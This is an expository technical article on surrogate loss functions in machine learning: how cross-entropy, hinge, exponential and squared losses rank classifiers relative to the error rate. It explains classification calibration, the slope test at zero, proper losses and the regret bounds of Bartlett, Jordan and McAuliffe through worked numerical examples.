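# Surrogate losses and whether they rank models as the target criterion does

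## How a loss ranks models, and what it means for two losses to agree

In machine learning, a loss function assigns a number to each prediction, higher for worse predictions, and training adjusts a model to lower the average of these numbers. The target criterion is the measure that one ultimately wants to be low. For a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, it is usually the error rate, the share of wrong answers. Because the error rate is hard to minimise directly, people almost always train on an easier loss, called a surrogate loss, such as cross-entropy or the hinge loss. They hope that a model with a low surrogate loss will also make few mistakes.

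In *Beyond Surrogates*, Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) describe this hope as a monotonicity assumption that the target measure improves when the surrogate falls. The assumption is false in general, and ten data points are enough for a counterexample. Weaker versions are true, some of them for every data distribution. The theory of surrogate losses is mostly about which weaker version holds, and when.

### Scores, margins and risk

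The simplest setting is binary classification. Each input $x$, such as an email, has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. A model $f$ gives the input a real-valued score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The margin is the label times the score, $m = y f(x)$, so a score of 2 on an email labeled −1 gives a margin of −2. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

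The risk of a model under a loss $\ell$ is its expected loss over the data distribution:

$$R_\ell(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. In practice the distribution is unknown, so training uses the average loss over a finite sample. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe's *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), the standard reference for the binary case, identifies three sources of error: the finite sample, the limited set of available models, and the surrogate loss. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, the paper assumes a known distribution and allows every function as a model. Most of the basic definitions rest on the same assumptions.

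Labels can be noisy, in that the same input sometimes comes with +1 and sometimes with −1. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that the label is +1 given the input $x$. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 wherever $\eta(x)$ is above 1/2 and −1 wherever it is below, and no classifier has a lower error rate. Where $\eta(x) = 0.7$, it is wrong 30% of the time. A model that predicts −1 there is wrong 70% of the time, so its sign costs it an extra 0.4, which is $|2\eta(x) - 1|$. Averaging this extra cost over all the inputs where a model has the wrong sign gives its excess error:

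$$R(f) - R^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{sign} f(x) \neq \mathrm{sign}(2\eta(x)-1)\}\;|2\eta(x)-1|\right]$$

A model's excess risk is its risk minus the lowest risk that any model could reach, whether risk is measured by a surrogate or by the error rate. Many papers use "regret" for this quantity, or for the gap between a model's risk and that of the best model in some limited set. A model with zero excess error can still make many errors if the labels are noisy enough.

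### Five losses, and why training avoids the error rate

All five of the usual losses depend on the margin alone.

| Loss | Formula | at $m=-2$ | at $m=0.5$ | at $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if $m \le 0$, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | 9 | 0.25 | 1 |

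Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, uses the exponential loss. Unlike the others, the squared loss rises again when the margin exceeds 1, so it can penalize a correct prediction for having too large a margin. The logistic loss is the same as binary cross-entropy. If we read the score as log-odds, the model's probability for +1 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-f(x)})$, and $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label.

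The error rate is hard to minimise directly. Modern training uses a gradient to find the direction in which a tiny change of the parameters lowers the loss fastest, then takes a small step that way. The zero-one loss gives no such direction because, as Cho (2025) explains in *Machine Learning*, it is piecewise constant in the parameters. A tiny change almost never flips a prediction, so the loss stays the same, and the only option left is to try out parameter settings more or less blindly.

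There is also a barrier that no clever optimiser removes. Take linear classifiers, also called half-spaces, which predict by the side of a flat boundary on which an input falls. If some boundary separates the two labels perfectly, fast algorithms find one. If none does, finding the boundary with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard: a fast (polynomial-time) algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that most computer scientists think have none. Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues (2010), in *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard*, proved a drastic form of this. Suppose that a very simple rule, an AND of some yes/no features, fits 99% of the examples. It is still NP-hard to find a half-space that is right on 51% of them, and a constant answer already gets 50%. (Any small constant can take the place of the 1%.)

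These are worst-case results. According to *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015), the strong NP-hardness proofs cover only algorithms that must return a half-space, not learners that may return another kind of classifier. Small problems can also be solved exactly. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives a method whose running time grows as $N^{D+1}$ for $N$ examples with $D$ features. With a thousand examples, two features require on the order of a billion steps, which is feasible, but twenty features require on the order of $10^{63}$, which is not.

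Convex surrogates get round both obstacles. A convex function never curves downward, so it has no false valleys where descent could get stuck. When the model is linear in its parameters, the average of a convex loss is also convex in them, and Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) note in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that minimising it usually takes only polynomial time. But finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard. So, unless P = NP, any surrogate that can be minimised in polynomial time must have data sets on which its best linear model is not the best under the error rate.

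One can try to approximate the zero-one loss more closely by softening it directly. Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, pass the scores through a layer that pushes the $k$ largest towards 1 and the rest towards 0, with a temperature that controls how strongly it pushes. They report better generalisation than with standard losses when training uses large batches. However, as the temperature goes to zero, the layer becomes a hard threshold and its gradient vanishes almost everywhere, so a closer approximation to the zero-one loss is also harder to train on.

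### The ordering that a loss induces

For a fixed data distribution, a loss assigns a risk to every candidate model, and sorting the models from lowest to highest risk gives the induced ordering. A reversal is a pair of models that the surrogate and the target criterion rank in opposite orders. The induced ordering is a property of the training procedure, and it need not match the designer's preferences or any that might be attributed to the trained system.

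A loss ranks models by the order of their risks, so any strictly increasing transformation of the risk preserves the ranking. Language model researchers often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average cross-entropy and therefore ranks models in the same order. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant also preserves the ranking, as when Bartlett and colleagues rescale the logistic loss in their plots so that its curve lies above the zero-one step.

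Transforming the loss on each example before averaging can change the ranking, even if the transformation is strictly increasing. Suppose that model C misses two target values by 0.5 each, while model D hits one exactly and misses the other by 0.9. The mean absolute error is 0.5 for C and 0.45 for D, so D ranks first. The mean squared error is 0.25 for C and 0.405 for D, so C ranks first. Squaring is strictly increasing on nonnegative numbers, but it gives large misses more weight relative to small ones, so the mean squared error is not a function of the mean absolute error.

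*An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) compared 18 measures, including accuracy and cross-entropy. Some were redundant. For example, the probabilistic rank rate always led to the same choice of model as absolute error. But most measured different things, and in many situations the choice of model depended on the measure. The differences were larger for small data sets, for problems with more than two classes, and for classes of very unequal size.

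### Four grades of agreement

The strongest requirement is that, for every pair of models $f$ and $g$, whenever the target criterion is lower for $f$ than for $g$, the surrogate is lower for $f$ too. Ling, Huang and Zhang (2003), in *AUC*, use a slightly weaker definition, under which two measures are strictly consistent if they never rank a pair of models in strictly opposite orders. A constant loss satisfies this definition with any target because it ties every pair, so they also require the better measure to separate more pairs, as exam marks out of 100 separate students who share the letter grade A.

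They also measure partial agreement between two measures, which is the share of pairs they order the same way among the pairs that both separate. They compare accuracy with AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Over all possible rankings of five positive and five negative examples, the two agree on 19,742 pairs of rankings and conflict on 766, a share of 0.963. With sixteen examples the share is 0.935. These figures weight all rankings equally. The candidates in a real model comparison are far from a uniform draw, so the share there could be much higher or lower.

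No convex surrogate with a downward slope at zero, including the four in the table above, orders all pairs of models as the error rate does. Let $f$ be right with margin 1 on every example except one, where its margin is $-t$, and let $g$ be wrong on every example with margin −0.01. The error rate ranks $f$ first, since $g$ is wrong 100% of the time. But the surrogate loss on $f$'s one mistake grows at least in proportion to $t$, so for large enough $t$ it exceeds the loss on all of $g$'s mistakes combined, and the surrogate ranks $g$ first.

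A weaker requirement is that two losses share the same best model. Pu and colleagues call one measure "Bayes-subsumed" by another if every model that is optimal for the first is also optimal for the second, and "Bayes-equivalent" if the two sets of optimal models are the same. A surrogate only needs to be Bayes-subsumed by the target. For example, the error rate has a very large set of optimal models, because any scores with the right signs minimize it, whereas the logistic loss has one best score at each input with noisy labels. The logistic loss still meets the requirement because its best model is also optimal for the error rate. However, sharing a best model doesn't guarantee that two losses rank suboptimal models the same way, and in practice the models being compared are always suboptimal.

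A regret bound covers those models. It has the form

$$\text{target regret of } f \;\le\; g(\text{surrogate regret of } f)$$

for every model $f$, where $g$ is a non-decreasing function that shrinks to zero as its argument does. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, calls this an H-consistency bound when it holds for a particular set of models H, the hypothesis class. The shape of $g$ matters a great deal. If $g(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon$, a surrogate regret of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 1%. If $g(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the same guarantee needs a surrogate regret of 0.0001. And a bound is still only a ceiling. With the square root, surrogate regrets of 0.01 and 0.02 put the excess errors below 10% and about 14%, and the model with the higher ceiling may well make fewer mistakes.

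The last possibility is that the two losses agree only in the limit, meaning that the target regret goes to zero for any sequence of models whose surrogate regret goes to zero. When the models can be any functions, this is Bayes-consistency. It comes with no rate, so it does not bound the error at any particular stage of training. Zhong criticises consistency results in general for this, because they give no guarantee for the approximate minimisers obtained from a finite sample.

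A regret bound implies agreement in the limit, which in turn implies the same best model whenever the surrogate has one. This second implication follows from considering a sequence that repeats the surrogate's best model forever. None of these three grades implies agreement on the order of an arbitrary pair of models. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for margin losses with every function available, a surrogate that agrees with the error rate in the limit on every distribution also satisfies a regret bound on every distribution, so the first two grades are equivalent in this important case.

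### A reversal on ten points

Two models predict the labels of ten data points, and those labels are certain. Model A gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on nine points and 0.001 on the tenth. Model B gives it 0.6 on six points and 0.4 on the other four, so A is wrong once and B is wrong four times. For losses that need a score, the score is the log-odds.

| Measure (average over ten points) | Model A | Model B | Lower for |
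|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 40% | A |
| Cross-entropy | 0.786 | 0.673 | B |
| Hinge | 0.79 | 0.92 | A |
| Exponential | 100 | 1.0 | B |
| Squared | 7.54 | 1.00 | B |

Picking the model with the lower cross-entropy means picking the one with four times as many mistakes. A's cross-entropy is higher mainly because of the tenth point, which contributes 6.91 of the 7.86 total over the ten points. If A had given that point's true label a probability above roughly 0.003, cross-entropy would have ranked A first.

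The hinge loss can also rank the models differently from the error rate. It too grows without limit as the margin falls, and A's loss on the tenth point is even larger under it than under cross-entropy, 7.91 against 6.91. A still comes first because the hinge loss also penalizes B's hesitant answers more, with a total of 9.19 against 6.73. If A's probability on the tenth point drops below about 0.0003, the hinge loss ranks B first too. Ranking B first, as cross-entropy does, can be reasonable. A assigned a probability of one in a thousand to something that happened, and for a user who stakes money on the stated probabilities, that may matter more than B's three extra mistakes, which would make the error rate the wrong target for that user.

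The example also shows that a strictly increasing per-example transformation can reverse a ranking. Let $u$ be the probability that a model assigns to the wrong labels. The average of $u$ is 0.19 for A and 0.48 for B, so A ranks first. Cross-entropy averages $-\ln(1-u)$ instead, which is strictly increasing in $u$, and ranks B first.

The conflict disappears near the best possible model. A mistake means the true label got a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ to the total cross-entropy. So any model with an average cross-entropy below 0.069 on these ten points makes no mistakes. More generally, the error rate here is at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.693. This bound is 97% for B and 113% for A, so it doesn't constrain A. Cross-entropy and the error rate agree on the best model, and a regret bound connects them, but A and B are both too far from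 the best model for this to help rank them.

### The order of the checks

Someone choosing a surrogate loss, or judging one already in use, can start with the test that takes the least work and stop at the first failure that matters.

1. Look at a single input, and ask whether a score with the wrong sign always costs strictly more than the best score (classification calibration).
2. Convert the gap in surrogate risk into a bound on excess error, and see whether the bound is small enough to be of use at the risk that training actually reaches.
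3. Find out whether the ranking of the candidate models would change under another reasonable loss.
4. Replace "all functions" by the models that training can choose from, since Ben-David and colleagues point out that calibration is relevant only if the Bayes classifier is among them.
5. If the target is something other than the binary error rate, such as accuracy over many classes, the quality of a ranked list or robustness to tampered inputs, repeat the earlier steps for that target.
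6. Measure how often the surrogate and the target disagree on trained networks, language models included.
7. Where the data are human preferences, or the quantity that training optimises is a proxy reward, work out what the target criterion is before asking whether anything agrees with it.

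## Check the surrogate at a single input

A model's surrogate risk is an average over inputs. If the model can be any function, its score at each input can be chosen independently, so the best model has the best score at every input. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, uses this fact to study surrogates one input at a time. If the score with the lowest expected surrogate loss at some input has the wrong sign, more data and longer training only bring the model closer to the wrong answer there. If the best score has the right sign however noisy the labels are, the best model under the surrogate also has the lowest possible error rate. A question about every model and every data distribution therefore reduces to one about a function of a single variable, which a few lines of algebra can usually answer.

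### The test

Take a surrogate $\phi$ that depends only on the margin, and an input whose label is +1 with probability $\eta$. A score of $\alpha$ has margin $\alpha$ if the label turns out to be +1 and $-\alpha$ if it turns out to be −1. The expected loss at this input, known as the conditional risk, is therefore

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\phi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha)$$

The test of Bartlett and colleagues then goes as follows:

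1. Find $H(\eta)$, the lowest value that the conditional risk reaches or approaches over all scores.
2. Find $H^-(\eta)$, the lowest value over wrongly signed scores. These are the scores at or below 0 when $\eta$ is above 1/2, and those at or above 0 when $\eta$ is below 1/2.
3. Check that $H^-(\eta) > H(\eta)$ for every $\eta$ except 1/2.

A surrogate that passes is classification-calibrated. The value 1/2 is exempt because both labels are then wrong half the time. A score of exactly 0 counts as wrongly signed because it doesn't separate the labels, and whatever convention breaks the tie may pick the worse one. Swapping the two labels and flipping the sign of the score leaves the conditional risk unchanged, so it is enough to check values of $\eta$ above 1/2. (With more than two classes there is no single sign to check, and the test takes a different form.)

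For the exponential loss at $\eta = 0.6$, the conditional risk is $0.6e^{-\alpha} + 0.4e^{\alpha}$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $e^{2\alpha} = 1.5$, so the best score is about 0.203 and $H(0.6)$ is about 0.980. The risk rises as the score moves left from there, so the best wrongly signed score is 0, where the risk is exactly 1. This is about 0.020 above $H(0.6)$, so the surrogate passes at this $\eta$. For a general $\eta$, the same calculation gives $H(\eta) = 2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ and $H^-(\eta) = 1$. Since $H(\eta)$ is below 1 everywhere except at $\eta = 1/2$, the exponential loss passes.

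Checking the sign of the best score doesn't always work, because some surrogates don't have a best score at every $\eta$. At $\eta = 1$, the exponential loss falls toward zero as the score grows but never reaches it. Training doesn't reach the exact optimum either, and if $H^-$ and $H$ were equal, wrongly signed scores could have a loss arbitrarily close to the optimum.

### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex surrogate $\phi$ is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at 0 and $\phi'(0) < 0$. This test is much quicker than computing $H$ and $H^-$ because it depends only on the shape of the loss curve at a margin of zero.

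This is enough because the slope of the conditional risk at $\alpha = 0$ is $(2\eta - 1)\phi'(0)$, which is negative when $\eta$ is above 1/2 and $\phi'(0)$ is negative. A small positive score then has a lower conditional risk than a score of 0. A convex curve never drops below its tangent lines, and the tangent at 0 rises to the left, so every negative score has a higher conditional risk than a score of 0. So $H^-(\eta)$ equals $\phi(0)$, and $H(\eta)$ is lower.

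All four of the usual convex surrogates pass this check. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) lists their best scores and lowest conditional risks, which give the following values.

| Surrogate | $\phi'(0)$ | Best score | Best score at $\eta=0.6$ | $H(0.6)$ | $H^-(0.6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | −1 | 1 if $\eta>1/2$, −1 if $\eta<1/2$ | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
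| Logistic | −1/2 | $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.405 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Exponential | −1 | $\frac12\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | 0.203 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Squared | −2 | $2\eta-1$ | 0.2 | 0.96 | 1 |

The hinge loss's corner does no harm because it is at a margin of 1, not zero. Between −1 and 1 its conditional risk is the straight line $1 - (2\eta-1)\alpha$, so the best score is at one end. The gap between the last two columns is 0.2 for the hinge loss and only about 0.02 for the logistic and exponential losses. Bartlett and colleagues use such gaps to bound the excess error, through what they call the ψ-transform. The shortcut is also quick to apply to less familiar losses. For example, the boosting algorithm ARC-X4 uses $|1-m|^5$, which passes because it is convex with a slope of −5 at zero.

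People sometimes give the hinge loss a different weight for each label, for instance when one label is rare. Steinwart (2005) points out in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers* that the score with the lowest expected loss can then have the wrong sign. For example, if the weight is 3 for the label +1 and 1 for the label −1, then at $\eta = 0.4$ a score of 1 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while a score of −1 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 × 2 = 2.4. Training therefore leads to a prediction of +1, although −1 is more likely.

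Whether that counts as a failure depends on the target. If missing a +1 is three times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule predicts +1 whenever $\eta$ is above 1/4, and the weighted hinge loss has the same cut-off. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) gives a version of the slope test for unequal costs, which it credits to Scott (2012). This version also needs only derivatives at 0. In this example, the slope of the conditional risk at 0 is $1 - 4\eta$, which changes sign at $\eta = 1/4$.

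### Surrogates that fail

The perceptron, an early linear classifier, has the loss $\max(0, -m)$, which fails the slope test, as Bach notes, because it has a corner at 0. It fails even though it is convex, is zero for every right answer, and grows with the size of the error. For any $\eta$ strictly between 0 and 1, a positive score $\alpha$ has expected loss $(1-\eta)\alpha$ and a negative one has $\eta|\alpha|$, so a score of 0 minimizes the expected loss, whether $\eta$ is 0.51 or 0.99. A model that outputs 0 for every input therefore has the lowest possible risk without having learned anything. Moving the curve one unit to the right gives the hinge loss, which passes the test.

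A less obvious failure is Example 8 of Bartlett and colleagues:

$$\phi(\alpha) = \begin{cases} e^{-2\alpha} & \text{if } \alpha \le 0 \\ e^{-\alpha} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This loss is strictly convex and strictly decreasing in the margin, but its slope is −2 just to the left of 0 and −1 just to the right. At $\eta = 0.6$, moving the score up from 0 raises the conditional risk at a rate of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, and moving it down raises the risk at a rate of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. So the best score is 0, and $H$ and $H^-$ are both 1. A score of −0.001 has a conditional risk only 0.0008 above the minimum, yet it predicts −1. That prediction is wrong 60% of the time, while the lowest possible error rate is 40%.

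The best score is 0 for every $\eta$ between 1/3 and 2/3. Outside that range it has the right sign but can be small, such as about 0.05 at $\eta = 0.7$. This loss would therefore do no harm on data where the less likely label always has a probability below 1/3. For any convex loss that never increases with the margin, the slopes on either side of the corner determine how much label noise the loss can tolerate. If the slopes have sizes $a$ on the left and $b$ on the right, the best score is 0 for all $\eta$ between $b/(a+b)$ and $a/(a+b)$. For the perceptron loss, $b$ is 0, so the range runs from 0 to 1.

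The loss in Example 8 lies above the zero-one loss everywhere and still fails. It is therefore also a counterexample to the common argument that lowering a surrogate must lower the error rate because the surrogate is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. Lin (2001), in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification*, had already objected that minimising an upper bound is quite different from minimising the original function, and Bach calls the argument misleading except where a perfect classifier exists.

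The reverse implication does hold. Bartlett and colleagues proved that any classification-calibrated loss can be scaled up to lie above the zero-one loss. The perceptron loss is 0 at a margin of 0, so no scaling can lift it above the zero-one loss there, which is another quick way to show that it is not classification-calibrated.

### Surrogates that are not convex

For a non-convex loss, a downward slope at 0 is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the full test. The loss may slope down at 0 and still take much lower values at some negative margins, in which case the best score can have the wrong sign. The zero-one loss has no slope at 0 because it jumps there, but it passes the full test easily. At $\eta = 0.6$, its $H$ is 0.4 and its $H^-$ is 0.6.

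The sigmoid loss $1 - \tanh(km)$, with $k$ a positive constant, is an S-shaped curve that falls from 2 to 0 and looks like a smoothed step. Its conditional risk is

$$C_\eta(\alpha) = 1 - (2\eta-1)\tanh(k\alpha)$$

When $\eta$ is above 1/2, this risk falls as the score grows and approaches $2(1-\eta)$ without reaching it, so $H(0.6)$ is 0.8. Among scores at or below 0, the risk is lowest at 0, where it equals 1. The sigmoid loss passes the check with the same $H$ and $H^-$ as the hinge loss, but unlike the hinge loss, it is not convex.

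Lin had proved a general result that covers this case. If a loss is lower at $m$ than at $-m$ for every positive $m$, and its slope at 0 exists and is not zero, then any best score has the right sign, even if that score is infinite, as it is here. For the proof, suppose that $\eta$ is above 1/2 and $\alpha$ is positive. Moving from a score of $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$ changes the conditional risk by $(2\eta-1)(\phi(\alpha)-\phi(-\alpha))$, which is negative. Every negative score is therefore worse than the positive score of the same size, and the condition on the slope rules out a score of 0.

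### Recovering the probability or only the label

All four convex surrogates in the table pass, but their best scores carry different amounts of information about $\eta$. The best score $\alpha$ under the logistic loss is the log-odds, so $\eta = 1/(1+e^{-\alpha})$. The best score under the hinge loss is 1 at both $\eta = 0.51$ and $\eta = 0.99$, so it does not determine $\eta$.

Reid and Williamson (2009) set out the theory of losses that do recover $\eta$. They start with losses on the probability $q$ that a model states for the label +1. Such a loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when $q = \eta$, and strictly proper if no other $q$ gives an equally low value. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, because its expected value $-\eta\ln q - (1-\eta)\ln(1-q)$ has a single minimum, at $q = \eta$. The probability that the model gives to the wrong label is not a proper loss. When $\eta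 = 0.7$, its expected value is 0.42 at $q = 0.7$ but only 0.3 at $q = 1$, so minimising it produces overconfident models.

A link function converts a probability into a score, and a proper loss combined with a link is a composite loss. The logistic loss is cross-entropy with the link $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The link for the exponential loss is half of that, so a score $\alpha$ converts back to the probability $1/(1+e^{-2\alpha})$. For the squared loss, the link is $2p-1$ and the score converts back to $(1+\alpha)/2$. Using the wrong link gives wrong probabilities. For example, at $\eta = 0.9$ the best score under the exponential loss is about 1.10, which the logistic formula would convert to 0.75 instead of 0.9. The predicted labels don't change, since all three links convert a probability of 1/2 into a score of 0.

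A strictly proper loss is better for someone who needs probabilities or may want to move the cut-off later. If missing a +1 is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule predicts +1 whenever $\eta$ is above 0.1. A model trained with cross-entropy needs only a new cut-off, while one trained with the hinge loss must be retrained with new class weights. Reid and Williamson proved that a loss on probabilities is strictly proper exactly when it is calibrated at every cut-off, whereas classification calibration covers only the cut-off at 1/2.

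The hinge loss is suitable when only the label matters and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A model can reach the lowest hinge risk without separating $\eta = 0.7$ from $\eta = 0.9$. But the score that minimizes hinge risk jumps from −1 to 1 wherever $\eta$ crosses 1/2, and a continuous model can only approximate that. It isn't obvious that either type of loss produces better classifiers in practice. In 2004, Zhang knew of no practical evidence that logistic regression classified better than support vector machines.

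The word "calibrated" has a different meaning when it describes a model's probabilities. They are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the inputs to which the model assigns a probability of 0.7 have the label +1. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but a model trained on it provides no probabilities.

### What a pass guarantees

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a nonnegative margin loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is Bayes-consistent. Checking the loss at single inputs is therefore enough to tell whether driving the surrogate risk to its minimum also drives the error rate to its minimum on every data distribution.

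A distribution with only one input shows why a surrogate that fails the test can't be Bayes-consistent. If $H^-$ equals $H$ at some $\eta$ other than 1/2, wrongly signed scores can have conditional risk arbitrarily close to the optimum. If the single input has this $\eta$, a sequence of models with such scores can have excess surrogate risk that goes to zero while their excess error stays at $|2\eta-1|$.

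For the other direction, suppose that $\eta$ is 0.6 at every input and that a model's exponential risk is 0.002 above the minimum. Wherever the model has the wrong sign, its exponential risk is at least 0.0202 above the minimum, so it can have the wrong sign on at most about 10% of inputs. A wrong sign raises the probability of error at that input by 0.2, so the overall excess error is at most about 0.02. When $\eta$ varies between inputs, the smallest excess exponential risk from a wrong sign shrinks towards zero as $\eta$ approaches 1/2, but so does the excess error.

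Several people had proved parts of this theorem before. Lin called a loss Fisher consistent if its best score has the right sign, and showed that almost all the margin losses then in the literature qualified. Zhang gave the first general bound on excess error for convex losses. Steinwart showed, without assuming convexity, that the right sign is necessary for consistency and, for continuous losses, sufficient. Steinwart also showed that support vector machines and related methods, trained on finite samples, approach the lowest possible error rate as the data grow, provided that the functions they can combine are rich enough and the penalty on complexity shrinks slowly enough. Bartlett and colleagues dropped the continuity requirement and added the slope test. Recent work such as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still states the result for convex losses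 in that form.

The theorem requires a loss that is bounded below. Lin discusses the loss $-m$, which has no lower bound but is convex and has a slope of −1 at zero. At any single input, a score with the correct sign has a lower average loss than one with the wrong sign. But suppose two equally common inputs both always have the label +1. Scores of 1,000 and −1 give an average loss of −499.5. Raising the first score further lowers the average without limit, while the model stays wrong on half the data.

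The theorem also assumes that the model can be any function, which even specialists have overlooked. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) wrote in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* that calibration implies consistency, but they withdrew this in a corrigendum after other researchers found a counterexample with a restricted set of models. A loss that fails the test can still perform well. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio in which some losses that were consistent only for the set of models in use did significantly better than a Bayes-consistent one.

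Passing this check shows only that the surrogate's best model is also best under the target criterion. The surrogate can still rank other pairs of models in the wrong order. The squared loss passes, yet it prefers a model that is always wrong, with a margin of −1 on every example and a loss of 4, to a model that makes no mistakes, with a margin of 5 on every example and a loss of 16. Lin noticed that a loss can even penalize "too correct" answers severely and wrong answers only slightly, and still be Fisher consistent.

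## Convert a gap in surrogate risk into a bound on error

With a classification-calibrated surrogate, driving the surrogate risk all the way to its minimum also gives the lowest possible error rate. In practice training stops somewhere above the minimum, and one wants to know how many extra mistakes the model might then make. Bartlett and colleagues answer this with a function ψ that depends only on the loss. For every model $f$ and every data distribution,

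$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

The excess surrogate risk is at least ψ applied to the excess error. For a calibrated loss, ψ is strictly increasing, so inverting it gives an upper bound on the excess error.

### Where the bound comes from

Write $\theta$ for $|2\eta-1|$, the extra error from a wrong sign. The gap between $H^-$ and $H$ then becomes a function of $\theta$:

$$\tilde\psi(\theta)=H^-\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)-H\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right)$$

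$\tilde\psi(\theta)$ is the smallest excess surrogate risk that a wrongly signed score can have at an input where the wrong sign increases the error by $\theta$. The ψ-transform is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds $\tilde\psi$. For a convex calibrated surrogate, $\tilde\psi$ is already convex and the wrongly signed score with the lowest surrogate risk is 0, so $\psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-H\big(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$.

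The proof takes four steps.

1. The excess error is the average of $\theta(x)$ over all inputs, with 0 in place of $\theta(x)$ wherever the model decides correctly.
2. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So ψ of the excess error is at most the average of $\psi(\theta(x))$ over the wrongly decided inputs. The others still contribute nothing, because $\psi(0)=0$.
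3. At a wrongly decided input, $\psi(\theta(x))$ is at most $H^--H$, and no wrongly signed score has a conditional risk below $H^-$. So $\psi(\theta(x))$ is at most the model's conditional risk there minus $H(\eta(x))$.
4. At a correctly decided input, that difference is at least 0, so including these inputs can't lower the average. The average over all inputs is exactly $R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$.

Using Jensen's inequality can make the bound much looser when the model is wrong on only a few inputs. In the earlier case, where $\eta$ is 0.6 everywhere and the exponential risk is 0.002 above its minimum, a direct count limited the excess error to about 0.02. The general bound, which must hold for every distribution, is 0.063.

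### The transform for four losses

The squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)^2$, is the squared loss without the penalty on margins above 1. Both losses have the same $H$, so they have the same ψ. For the logistic loss, $H$ is the binary entropy $h(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. The last three columns give the upper bound on excess error for excess surrogate risks of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.0001.

| Surrogate | $\phi(0)$ | $H\big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$ | $\psi(\theta)$ | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
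|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | $1-\theta$ | $\theta$ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Squared hinge | 1 | $1-\theta^2$ | $\theta^2$ | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.010 |
| Exponential | 1 | $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | $\ln 2$ | $h\big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$ | $\ln 2-h\big(\frac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$ | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.014 |

The logistic ψ has no simple inverse, but its series $\theta^2/2+\theta^4/12+\dots$ has only positive terms, so it is at least $\theta^2/2$. The same lower bound holds for the exponential loss. If the excess surrogate risk is $\varepsilon$, the excess error is therefore at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ for both losses.

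The same model can have a different excess risk under each loss, so the table, which compares the losses at 0.02, does not show that the hinge loss gives the best guarantee. Suppose that $\eta$ is 0.6 everywhere and a model gives every input a score of 0.1. It makes the optimal decision for every input, so its excess error is 0. Its excess risk is 0.18 under the hinge loss, 0.011 under the logistic loss, 0.010 under the squared hinge and 0.005 under the exponential loss. The ceilings on its excess error are then 0.18, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, respectively, so the hinge loss gives the weakest guarantee of the four.

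Some losses are also easier to minimize. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give the standard worst-case rates: after $T$ steps of gradient descent, the gap to the minimum shrinks like $1/T$ for a smooth convex loss but only like $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the hinge loss, because of its corner. Conversion takes the square root of the smooth loss's gap but not of the hinge loss's, so both bounds on excess error shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. With accelerated gradient methods, the smooth loss's gap shrinks like $1/T^2$, so its bound shrinks like $1/T$, faster than the hinge loss's.

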